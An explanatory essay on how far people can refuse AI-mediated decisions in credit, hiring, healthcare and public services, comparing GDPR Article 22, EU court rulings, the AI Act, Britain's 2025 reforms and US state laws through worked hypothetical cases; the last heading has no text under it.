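# Declining AI: whether people can still refuse it in hiring, government services, healthcare and education

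## What does it mean to decline AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work that once required human judgement. They sort job applications, estimate whether a borrower will repay, write up what a patient tells a doctor and answer questions in ordinary language. People operate some of these systems themselves, as they would a word processor. Others are built into the procedures of banks, employers, hospitals and government offices, and people encounter them simply by applying for something. Both are forms of "AI mediation", in which an AI system stands between a person and a service or decision. Declining AI most commonly means trying to get the same service or decision without AI mediation.

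In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis on bias in automated decisions, Ferrara (2026) argues that the algorithms used to decide who gets credit or a job interview now work less like technical instruments and more like institutions. This explains much of why AI is hard to decline, since a person who avoids an institution, unlike one who avoids an instrument, usually has to go without what it provides.

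Americans seem to distinguish between using AI and being subject to its decisions. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but they are far less comfortable when AI makes decisions about them. Someone may want to decline AI in one sense and use it freely in the other, and the phrase "opting out of AI" tends to obscure which sense the speaker means.

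### Operating, assessment and data

The simplest way to decline AI is not to use AI tools. A job applicant can write her own covering letter without a chatbot. But her choice does not stop the employer from feeding the letter to an AI program that ranks applicants.

Even this refusal is easier at home than at work. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) describes artists who disliked generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) and tried not to use it. Their employers' and clients' views varied, and artists felt more pressure to use the tools when those views clashed with their own. Some had to use them against their wishes.

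Declining to be assessed or served by AI is different from declining to use it, and often harder. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025), a paper on how organisations can assess the effects of their AI systems on people's rights, distinguishes the "user" of a system from the "AI subject". At an automated passport gate, the user is the immigration officer who oversees it and the subject is the passenger. A passenger who objects can join the queue for a staffed desk. He may use a translation app to read the signs on the way, so he can use one AI system while declining assessment by another. But if the officer at the desk uses the same face-matching software, AI still assesses the passenger, though he now has a person to talk to.

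The officer also has much more power than the passenger. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) calls people in their positions decision makers and decision subjects, and treats decision makers as a buffer: a doctor who oversees a recommendation system can protect a patient from a bad recommendation. Decision subjects have fewer options, since the people who build and run a system sometimes use its opacity to escape liability. A doctor can therefore decline AI on a patient's behalf by ignoring the recommendation, but the patient can decline it herself only if someone offers her an alternative.

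A person may also object to supplying the text, images and records that developers use to build AI systems. A student who uses a chatbot every day can keep using it after switching off the setting that lets the company train later models on his conversations. His grandmother, who has never seen a chatbot, may have ten years of posts on a public gardening forum in the same company's training data. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, reports that universities that sign partnerships with AI companies are trying to keep their users' data out of model training. This is a form of collective refusal, in which a group declines for all its members.

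Kane, an ethicist, is sceptical of individual settings. A person may turn off location tracking in a social media app while a ride-hailing app still records their location, and companies can use the second app's data to fill the gap in the first's. Kane thinks the usual remedies, switching off a setting or giving up the service, rest on "false or incongruent choices". This seems right for information that many companies hold, but a little too strong for the student, whose setting does what he wants as long as the one company honours it.

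People who don't use AI are not necessarily refusing it. Sweidan and Ejercito (2022), in *Non-user*, divide non-use into voluntary cases, such as boycotts, and involuntary ones, where people lack access, permission or skill. An Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), found both kinds. Of 373 people who did not use AI chatbots, 40.5% had never heard of them or did not know how to use them, and 59.5% had chosen not to. Some of those who chose not to saw no use for a chatbot, which is closer to indifference than to objection.

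Counts of chatbot users also mislead, by understating how many people encounter AI. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a Pew Research Center survey, now rather old, in which 57% of US adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week and only 33% said they had ever used a chatbot. At least 24% of adults therefore reported interacting with AI that often without ever having used a chatbot, which is what most people now mean by "AI".

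### When a technology becomes infrastructure

How much a person loses by refusing something depends on how much else relies on it, and research on infrastructure has useful terms for describing this. Knox and Gambino (2023), in *Infrastructure*, point out that the prefix "infra-" means "below". *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice* (Star, 2002) starts from the same everyday picture of something that other things "run on". A person who turns on a tap relies on a vast system of pipes and water regulation but rarely thinks about it.

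Star, a sociologist who spent years watching scientists work with computers, then finds the picture too shallow. Tarmac is an object of research for a highway engineer, and the graphics of the web are an obstacle for a blind person. As she puts it, "One person's infrastructure is another's brick wall." *Steps Towards an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1994) had already described infrastructure as "always a relation, never a thing". A chatbot can therefore be infrastructure for some people and not for others. It is a toy to a retired man who wants crossword hints, but it is infrastructure to a call centre whose staff look up every answer with it, and to the caller, who never sees it. Infrastructure in this sense is a system that other activities depend on, usually unnoticed, so that avoiding it means giving up those activities.

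The 1994 paper also documents a system that never got that far, the Worm Community System, which was software for some 1,400 biologists in more than 100 laboratories who studied a tiny worm. Star and Ruhleder interviewed and observed more than 100 of them over three years. Most liked the system, but most had not signed on. Many chose Gopher, an early program for finding documents on the internet, or other tools that did less. They could decline because their daily work did not depend on the new software. The pressure came from whatever the campus had already settled on. A biologist who bought the Sun workstation that suited the system, at a university that had standardised on DOS machines, could end up in conflict with a computer centre that wanted to limit the kinds of machine it serviced. The problem was being out of step with everyone else, not any fault in the workstation, and much of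 the difficulty of declining AI is of the same kind.

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down together. Miller (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok Are Down for Thousands of Users*, remarked that anyone who relied on AI at work was probably having a bad day. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, put the complaints about ChatGPT at more than 35,000 in the United States and 2,800 in India. These figures show that many people noticed the outage, but not how many could simply wait an hour or write an email themselves.

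Failures can be much harder to notice when AI is part of an institution's procedures. If a screening program wrongly ranks an applicant last, she gets the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants, with no sign of the mistake.

The people who notice a system even when it hasn't broken down are often those it serves badly. Velho (2021), who studied wheelchair users on public transport, argues that the "invisibility" of infrastructure is a privilege. Passengers who can take the stairs have no reason to think about them. The equivalent for AI might be a job applicant whose strong accent causes a transcription program to garble their spoken answers. Such a person has the best reason to want another route, but may have no more power than anyone else to get one. Giving up the technology altogether is seldom attractive. Kane observes that someone who gives up a smartphone to protect their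 data also loses some of their ties to their community.

### Notice, opt-in, opt-out, human alternative and human review

Notice, opt-in and opt-out differ in how far they let people decline AI, though public debate often treats any sign, tick-box or complaints line as a way of saying no. A clinic that buys software to record consultations and draft the doctor's notes can give notice by telling patients about it, perhaps on a card at reception, but notice alone lets a patient do nothing except leave. Under opt-in, the software stays off until the patient agrees, while under opt-out it runs unless the patient objects. They differ in the default, which is what happens to a person who does nothing. A patient who is too ill or too rushed to read the card is therefore recorded under opt-out but not under opt-in. Kane notes that most internet users do not read the terms they accept, so for them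 the default determines the outcome.

Medical research has a stricter arrangement, informed consent, which Kane takes as a model. Participants learn the aims, procedures and risks of a study before agreeing to join, and in nearly all studies they may withdraw at any time. But informed consent is harder to apply when researchers use AI to infer a person's mental health from phone records and cannot fully explain how the system does so.

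A human alternative is a way to get the same service or decision without the AI system. In a clinic, for example, the doctor could type the notes herself. Without such an alternative, a right to opt out has little practical value. If the clinic responds to every objection by suggesting that the patient register elsewhere, patients can object but still can't have a consultation there without AI.

In human review, a person re-examines a decision after the AI system has made or shaped it, as when the doctor reads and corrects the draft notes. Review may well catch a mistake, but it does not help a patient who did not want the recording at all. The safeguards in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, are mostly of this kind. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) quotes them as human intervention, a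 chance for people to express their point of view and a right to contest the decision.

Review also depends on the information and tools available to the person seeking it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a loan applicant who learns why an algorithm turned her down but still cannot challenge the result, because knowing the reason for a decision is not enough to show that it was wrong. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026), people in her position would need to see the data the system held about them, test how other inputs would change the outcome and add facts the system lacked. They would also need to know whether other models, equally accurate overall, would have produced a different result. The paper concedes that replying to everything people sent in could be costly for the organisation. Challenging a decision this way would also be a lot of work for the applicant.

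### When a refusal is realistic

A refusal is realistic when four things are true of the person who makes it:

1. She knows that AI plays a part.
2. She has a human alternative of comparable quality.
3. She can bear its cost in time and money.
4. Nobody penalises her for choosing it.

A person who fails any one of the four conditions cannot decline AI. The conditions concern practice, not law. One customer may meet all four without any legal right to refuse, because a shop happens to have staff answering its phones, while another may have the right but fail on cost. Whether the law should guarantee an alternative to AI is a separate dispute, in which *The Right to Refuse AI* (2026), for example, appeals to the environment, dignity in care and freedom of thought.

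To decline AI, people have to know it is being used, and often they don't. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports a survey by the polling company Gallup and Telescope, an organisation that invests in AI, in which nearly all Americans used products with AI features and 64% did not realise it. According to Semafor's *Most people don't know AI is backing their everyday apps*, the survey asked 4,000 adults whether they had used AI-enabled products in the past week and, separately, which products they had used from a list that included Siri, Google Maps and Instagram. The 64% are people whose two answers did not match. Some of them may not think of a map as AI. But a scoring program on a bank's computers is much harder to notice than a product people use themselves.

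The quality and speed of a decision need weighing together, because people trade one for the other. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) describes an experiment in which 987 Americans chose between a public servant and an AI program to decide welfare claims. The public servant took eight weeks. The program was between one and six weeks faster and wrongly rejected between 5% and 30% more claims. People who answered from their own point of view accepted, on average, a loss of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy for each week they saved. So a human route that is more accurate but much slower will not suit everyone, even people with no objection to human officials. The choices were hypothetical, and someone who urgently needed the money might accept a greater loss of accuracy to save a week.

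Some disadvantages of the human route, such as a longer wait, affect everyone who uses it. A penalty is a disadvantage that somebody imposes on a person for having chosen that route. Often it is an adverse inference, a negative conclusion that an organisation draws about people from the option they chose. For example, a recruiter might decide that a candidate who would rather not talk to an interview program must be bad with technology.

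An invented case shows how the conditions work. Ruth, a baker, wants to borrow £12,000 for a new oven. Her bank takes applications online and a program scores them in a few minutes, but she would prefer a person to judge her accounts. The bank promises a quick decision on the application form but mentions the program only some pages into the terms. Ruth reads the terms, but customers who skip them cannot decline the scoring because they don't know about it.

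Ruth telephones and books an appointment at a branch. The loan officer types her figures into the same program and looks at the score before he gives an opinion. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses almost this example to show the limits of the GDPR's rule. The rule covers only solely automated decisions, those in which no human takes a meaningful part, so it does not apply when a bank employee follows an AI recommendation without merely rubber-stamping it. Legally, a person made the decision, but Ruth still has no human alternative because the score influenced it.

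Suppose the bank also employs an underwriter, a specialist in credit risk, who reads accounts by hand, never sees a score and is about as accurate as the program. She needs three weeks, and the bank charges £150 for her time. Ruth's old oven still works, so she can wait and pay. A baker whose oven died on Monday cannot, and for him the same offer is no real alternative. (Neither of them has withheld any data. The bank may use their repayment records to build the next version of the program.)

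The underwriter approves the loan at an interest rate one percentage point above the online rate. The £150 has already covered her time, so the extra point must have another explanation, but the offer letter doesn't include one. The bank may give a discount to attract customers to its website. Or it may have found that people who avoid the scoring program default more often, and so charge all of them more. That would be an adverse inference, and it would penalize Ruth even if the bank is right about the average.

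## What can people refuse under European and British law?

Neither European nor British law gives someone like Ruth a general right to have a person, rather than a program, judge her loan application. Both have narrower rules for solely automated decisions, and most of the rights in those rules begin only once the program has decided. In the European Union the main rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Britain kept a copy after leaving the EU, then replaced it in February 2026 with a more permissive version.

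### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. Automatically cancelling someone's housing benefit has a legal effect. Automatically rejecting an online loan application does not, but the GDPR's preamble gives it as an example of a significant effect, along with recruitment without human involvement. A streaming service's choice of the next film is far too minor to count.

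The GDPR permits such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has given explicit consent. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, require either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

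Only the consent exception lets a person refuse beforehand. Consent is valid under the GDPR only if the person gave it freely and could have refused without detriment, so a bank that relies on it needs another process for customers who decline. The contract exception requires no one's agreement, so the bank has good reason to prefer it.

The scope of the contract exception depends on what counts as "necessary". In joint guidance finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators said that automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work. But they accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might have no practical way to sift them without automation. An applicant for a popular job can therefore lose the right to refuse automated sifting because so many other people applied.

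### A prohibition or a right to object?

For years lawyers disagreed about whether people had to object to automated decisions before Article 22 of the GDPR protected them. The article appears among the GDPR's individual rights, and its first paragraph grants a "right not to be subject to" automated decisions. On one reading, which the legal scholar Luca Tosoni defended in 2021, a company may therefore automate until somebody objects. The regulators treated the article as a prohibition that binds the company whether or not anyone complains. Their reading makes better sense of the exceptions. If people had to object first, an exception for explicit consent would have little purpose, because anyone content with automated decisions could simply not object.

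The disagreement matters because a right to object protects only customers who learn about the program and opt out, while a prohibition also protects those who never learn about it. The Court of Justice of the EU settled the question in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It called Article 22 a prohibition in principle and held that a company can breach it even if the person affected never invoked it.

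This helped people who don't object more than people who do. Once an exception applies, under either reading, a customer who dislikes the program still has no right to stop it in advance.

### When a human is in the loop

Once an employee takes a real part in a decision, as Ruth's loan officer may have done, the person affected loses both the prohibition and the safeguards in Article 22. A company can therefore avoid the article by having an employee review the program's output before the decision is made. In their guidance, regulators require this employee to have the authority and competence to change the outcome and to consider all the relevant data, and they warn companies not to fabricate human involvement to get round the rule. But a customer cannot see whether the employee met these requirements, and even public officials, who have a duty to decide fairly, rarely overrule algorithms.

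Courts sometimes check whether an employee's review of an automated decision was meaningful. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of drivers whom Uber had shut out of its app over alleged fraud. Uber argued that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. The drivers had lost in the lower court two years earlier, and few people who are refused a loan or a job interview would pursue a case that far.

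A 2024 EU directive on platform work has since given workers like these firmer protection. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026, and it requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. This requirement is as close as EU law comes to guaranteeing a human decision, although a program may still flag the account first.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), one company calculated a score and another acted on it. A lender in Germany had turned a woman down, and she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

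The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, borrowers would face a gap in protection, because the lender would be responsible for the decision without knowing how the score was produced, while the agency, which did know, would owe them nothing under Article 22.

After this ruling, it matters less whether a person was involved and more how much weight that person gave the score. The German court that referred the case had reported that banks almost always refused consumer loans to people with low scores, so the Court of Justice did not need to consider a lender that rejects, say, half of its low scorers. SCHUFA maintains that lenders generally treat its score as important but not decisive. It is also unclear whether the reasoning extends to a bank that does its own scoring, since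 that bank can explain its own program and the gap that concerned the Court does not arise.

### A credit refusal, step by step

Suppose Jonas, who lives in Cologne, applies for a €6,000 car loan on a bank's website. The bank buys his credit score from an agency, and its program rejects every applicant whose score is below a fixed threshold. A minute later, the bank emails him a rejection.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to the bank because no employee took part in its decision to refuse credit, and the regulation's preamble gives such a refusal as an example of a significant effect. It also applies to the credit agency, because the bank's program uses a fixed threshold and so draws on the agency's score as strongly as possible.

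Whether the refusal was lawful depends on the exceptions. The bank will probably rely on the contract. EU law obliges lenders to check that consumers can repay, but the bank must still show that the check has to be automatic. That will be hard if a clerk could do it in ten minutes, unless the bank receives too many applications for clerks to handle. The agency has a weaker case. Jonas has no contract with it and never consented, so it needs a law that authorises the scoring. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act had a provision on scoring, but in the SCHUFA judgment the Court of Justice expressed serious doubts that it was compatible with the GDPR.

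If no exception applies, the lender's refusal was unlawful, and Jonas can complain to a data protection authority or sue, though neither gets him the loan. If the contract exception holds, the refusal was lawful, and he can ask for human intervention. An employee with the power to change the result then looks at his file, and Jonas can point out that he has paid off a debt that the agency still lists as open. She may approve the loan or refuse it again for her own reasons. Either way, the program has already scored him, and Article 22 gave him no way to go straight to her.

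Jonas can't argue his case well without knowing why he failed. The GDPR entitles people in his position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the Court of Justice interpreted in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. The Court held that she could demand an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that the firm might tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court,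 which then weighs the firm's interests against hers.

For Jonas, this could mean learning that he was refused the loan because of the open debt, which he needs to know to contest the refusal. In 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for withholding such reasons after its program rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit score and a high, regular income. The bank had answered the customer's questions with only general remarks about its scoring. The fine did not stop the bank from automating later decisions.

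An EU directive on consumer credit, which national laws have had to apply since 20 November 2026, gives borrowers broader protection. They can demand an explanation and a human review whenever the lender's assessment "involves" automated processing, even if an employee has also looked at the score. But this directive too gives them no right to refuse the automated processing itself.

### Objecting to the use of data

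Article 21 of the GDPR gives people the right to object to the use of their personal data, but not to a decision itself. It applies when an organisation relies on its own "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires no consent, or on a task in the public interest. If someone objects, the organisation must stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. Only an objection to direct marketing always succeeds.

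In other cases a person has to give grounds relating to their "particular situation". Someone whose abusive former partner could use the data has such grounds, but someone who simply disapproves of AI may not, so Article 21 offers little to people who object on principle. Jonas cannot use it against the bank if the bank relies on its contract with him, because the article does not cover data processing based on a contract.

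Article 21 matters most for AI training. In May 2025 Meta began training its models on the public posts of adult users in the EU, relying on legitimate interests as its legal basis, and provided a form for objecting. A consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop this, and the court refused. People who missed the form had their posts included by default, as under any opt-out. Someone with years of posts on a gardening forum would find it harder to object, because they would first have to find out which companies had copied the posts.

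### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would have rewritten Article 22 to permit companies to take solely automated decisions with significant effects if one of the three exceptions applies. That rewording alone would allow the same decisions as the prohibition with three exceptions recognised in the SCHUFA ruling. The substantive change was to the contract exception. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would defeat Jonas's argument about the clerk.

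The Commission presented such changes as clarifications that would spare companies legal uncertainty. Critics thought they conceded too much. *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, describes Article 22 as one of the GDPR's "key safeguards against harmful automated decision-making".

The Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament must both agree to the proposal. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop the Article 22 change, along with the Commission's new definitions of personal data and scientific research.

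Governments took much longer to agree on the rest. In June the Council withdrew a draft from a meeting of the governments' ambassadors because it lacked support (Tar, 2026, *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*). The ambassadors again failed to agree on 7 October, but settled their negotiating mandate, document 14756/26, on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

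The Article 22 change seems to have stayed out of the member states' negotiating mandate. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the mandate's main changes to the GDPR, on personal data, biometric checks and AI training, and mentions none to automated decisions. A news summary can leave things out, but it would be unlikely to omit the return of such a contested change.

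Parliament has no position yet. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that the draft largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier civil liberties draft. Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments. In December *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that work in Parliament had paused over a split within the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group. Parliament and the Council cannot start negotiating until Parliament has agreed on a text, so for now Article 22 remains as it has been since 2018.

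The mandate could do more damage to people who want to keep their data out of AI. *AI* (2026), by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems's privacy group noyb, attacks a new Article 88bis on the use of personal data for AI. According to noyb, companies could assume that their legitimate interest prevails whenever they use personal data "in the context of AI", even data that people entered decades ago. The text refers to the right to object in Article 21, but noyb points out that this right would apply anyway. The Commission's proposal was better for people who want to refuse, because it gave them an unconditional right to object to AI uses of their data.

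An earlier version was more cautious than the final one as noyb describes it. The June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), let companies rely on legitimate interest "where appropriate", but not where a person's own interests or rights outweighed theirs. How much an objector would lose depends largely on whether the final law keeps that balancing test. If it does, Article 88bis mostly confirms what Meta already does. Without the test, objecting would be almost the only protection left, and people would still need a particular reason to object.

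### Notice and explanation under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, covers more decisions than Article 22 but gives people less power over them. Its strictest rules concern "high-risk" uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, school admissions and eligibility for public benefits. Under Article 26(11), an organisation that uses such a system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people it is doing so. This duty therefore covers decisions like the one made by Ruth's loan officer, who looks at the score, while Article 22 probably does not. Article 86 lets a person demand an explanation of a decision that seriously harms her interests, including the part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision.

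Neither article entitles an applicant to another route. If she learns that a program will rank her, she can withdraw or apply anyway. The notice meets the first condition of a realistic refusal, which is knowing that AI plays a part, but whether the others are met depends on the employer. The Act also requires the employer to put a competent person in charge of overseeing the system, but the applicant has no right to speak to that person.

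The Act bans a few uses of AI for everyone, so individuals don't have to refuse them. Since February 2025, for example, it has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons.

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, including the notices, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. The delay was in a separate part of the omnibus package, which moved much faster than the changes to the GDPR. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June. The European Parliament's announcement, *AI Act* (2026), presented the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) complained that they weakened the Act before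 its key safeguards had fully applied.

Both descriptions are fair, since the duties survive but nobody can rely on them for another year. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it depends on their definition of high risk, so it probably has little effect before the same date. Until then, job applicants in the EU have to rely on the GDPR, which requires employers to disclose solely automated decisions but barely covers programs that only rank candidates for a recruiter.

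### Britain after February 2026

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law in June 2025, and its rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. They replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. An organisation may now rely on any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data when it makes a solely automated decision that significantly affects someone. Those grounds include, in most cases, the organisation's own legitimate interests. In substance, the old restrictions now apply only to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

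In exchange, the organisation must tell people about the decision and give them much the same three safeguards as European law does. It no longer has to fit one of the three exceptions, which sometimes meant asking for consent. A British company that once had to ask, and find another way to deal with people who refused, can now use its program for everyone and offer human review afterwards. Ministers argued that this would let organisations automate with more confidence. People who accept automated decisions and only want mistakes corrected lose little, but those who never wanted the program involved have lost the one exception that gave them a say.

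Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. An organisation judging this must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, which means using data to predict things about a person. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling, but it does not bind them because the Court of Justice gave it after Britain had left the EU.

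Ruth would therefore have to argue that her loan officer, who looked at the score before forming an opinion, had no meaningful part in the decision. If she failed, none of the four articles would help her. If she succeeded, and the bank had turned her down, she could insist that someone with real authority look at her accounts again. The bank could not normally charge for that, because the law makes these rights free to use. It could still charge £150 for an underwriter who works without the score, since no law requires it to offer one.

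## What can people refuse under American law, and which countries guarantee a human or offline route?

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. Federal credit law requires lenders to give reasons when they reject an applicant, but it doesn't let the applicant choose whether a person or a program decides. Americans' rights to refuse therefore depend mostly on their state, and California's come closest to a right to refuse an automated decision in advance. A few places in Europe instead have laws that protect the human or offline route itself.

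### California's opt-out

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) set rules for "automated decisionmaking technology". They took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover programs that replace or substantially replace human decision-making about lending and other financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare, but not advertising.

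A program falls outside the rules if a person takes a real part in the decision, which means knowing how to interpret the program's output, analysing it together with any other relevant information and having the authority to change the result. This is close to the European regulators' test for meaningful involvement. An earlier draft also covered programs whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which would probably have included the score that Ruth's loan officer looked at. According to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, early drafts also covered any decision that involved a person's location or biometric data, and the agency said the cuts would simplify the rules and reduce costs for business.

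The rules cover less than the list of decisions suggests. They apply to businesses above a certain size, which leaves out government offices and many non-profit organisations, including a good number of hospitals and universities. California's privacy law also exempts most information that federal financial privacy law or medical privacy law already covers. If Ruth lived in California, the exemption would probably cover her loan application, although lending is on the list. The rules matter most for tenants, employees and job applicants.

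Before a company collects information to feed to a program, it must give Californians a prominent notice. The notice must name the specific decision, and "to make a significant decision" is too vague. It must also explain how to opt out, what kinds of information affect the output and how the company will decide about people who opt out. This last requirement is unusual. European law requires companies to disclose that a program is involved, but a full Californian notice lets people compare the automated process with the alternative before choosing.

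On paper, the opt-out is easy to use. A company that deals with people online must provide a form through a link in the notice, along with at least one other method, and it cannot make people open an account or prove their identity first. It may not retaliate against those who opt out, and it must wait a year before asking them to change their minds. If someone opts out before the program starts processing her data, the company may not start. If she opts out later, the company has up to 15 business days to stop. A later opt-out helps an employee whom a program assesses every week, but it does little for a flat-hunter whom a program rejected within a minute.

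The regulations set no deadline or quality standard for the alternative decision given to people who opt out. They also leave some doubt about whether that decision can still rely on the program's output. A program counts as automated decision-making technology only when it works without real human involvement, so a company might argue that it honours an opt-out by having a trained employee study the same program's score.

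Three exceptions let a company withhold the opt-out altogether:

- For any decision the rules cover, it can let people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the result.
- For hiring and for admission to courses, it can use a program solely to assess how well people would perform, provided the program works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.
- For assigning work and setting pay, it can use a program solely for those tasks, on the same conditions.

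The notice must identify the exception the company is using but need not show that the program meets the conditions, so an applicant has to rely on the company's claim unless the agency or the state's attorney general investigates.

### When the opt-out disappears

In a hypothetical case, Teresa applies for a job at a Fresno warehouse company with 3,000 employees and fills in an online questionnaire. A program ranks the answers and rejects everyone below a cut-off, and no recruiter looks at the rejected applications. The rules apply because the program alone denies people a job. But the company uses it only to predict who would do the work well, so it claims the hiring exception and tells Teresa this in its notice. Under this exception, she can neither opt out nor appeal. She can ask afterwards how the program processed her answers, but if she does not want it to rank her, she has to withdraw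 her application.

Suppose the program also estimates how likely each applicant is to look for another job within a year. The regulations exclude an interest in other employment from "performance at work", so the company is probably no longer assessing ability alone and loses the exception. Teresa could then click the link and have a recruiter read her answers.

The company can still avoid offering the opt-out by appointing a reviewer and inviting rejected applicants to appeal. Teresa must then let the program rank her before a person looks at her application. California gives companies 45 days to answer an appeal, which they can extend to 90, so the warehouse may well have filled the post by then.

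Teresa gets the job anyway. A program now assigns her shifts and calculates her bonus, and the exception for work and pay covers both. Another program tracks how fast she and her coworkers pick orders and dismisses the slowest. Neither employment exception covers dismissal, so the company must offer either an opt-out or an appeal. It will probably prefer the appeal, because only dismissed workers will use it, whereas managers would have to judge the speed of everyone who opted out. If a supervisor with real authority studied each case before dismissing anyone, the rules would not apply and the company would not have to offer either option.

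California lets businesses offer a human appeal instead of the right to refuse in advance for every decision on the list. Defenders can reasonably argue that a separate human process for every objector could cost a lot and benefit few people. But someone who objects to the program itself may still have to let it decide first and appeal afterward, as under the contract exception in European law.

### Colorado and the other states

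In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions, but it has never taken effect. Legislators delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026, then replaced it before that date. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the replacement's start date as 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it.

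Colorado's new law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, so a company cannot escape it simply by putting a person at the end of the process. In this respect it goes further than California's rules, but its rights come later, after an adverse outcome. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, such outcomes include a refusal, a termination or a serious reduction in what someone receives. The company then has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person can obtain the data it used, correct factual errors and ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, a company owes the review only where it is commercially reasonable, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a person whose request for review fails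 cannot sue.

This law gives people in Colorado no right to avoid the program beforehand, and neither did the original act, which focused on making companies manage the risk of discrimination. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, criticises the new version for repealing significant portions of the original. People who want to refuse lose less from the change than those who relied on the act to make the programs fairer.

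The right to object in advance comes instead from general privacy laws, which about twenty states now have. Most of these laws, though not Utah's or Iowa's, let residents opt out of profiling "in furtherance of decisions that produce legal or similarly significant effects", in the words of Virginia's act, which has applied since 2023. Virginia's broad list of such decisions covers lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment, healthcare and access to basic necessities such as food and water.

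Exemptions remove most of the opt-out in Virginia's act. The act does not protect people acting as employees or job applicants, and it does not apply to public bodies, non-profits, colleges, hospitals covered by federal health privacy law or financial institutions covered by federal financial privacy law. A tenant could use the opt-out against a large commercial landlord, but jobseekers, patients and borrowers, who have the most reason to want it, usually could not.

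Some states have adjusted the model. Colorado's privacy rules, which are separate from its AI law, let a company refuse an opt-out request if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Connecticut's opt-out was limited to solely automated decisions, but a 2025 amendment removed that limit from July 2026. Minnesota lets people question the result of profiling, learn what they might have done to get a different result, and have the company reconsider if the data was wrong. New York City and Illinois have laws on hiring software that rely mainly on telling people the software is being used.

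### Federal attempts to override state law

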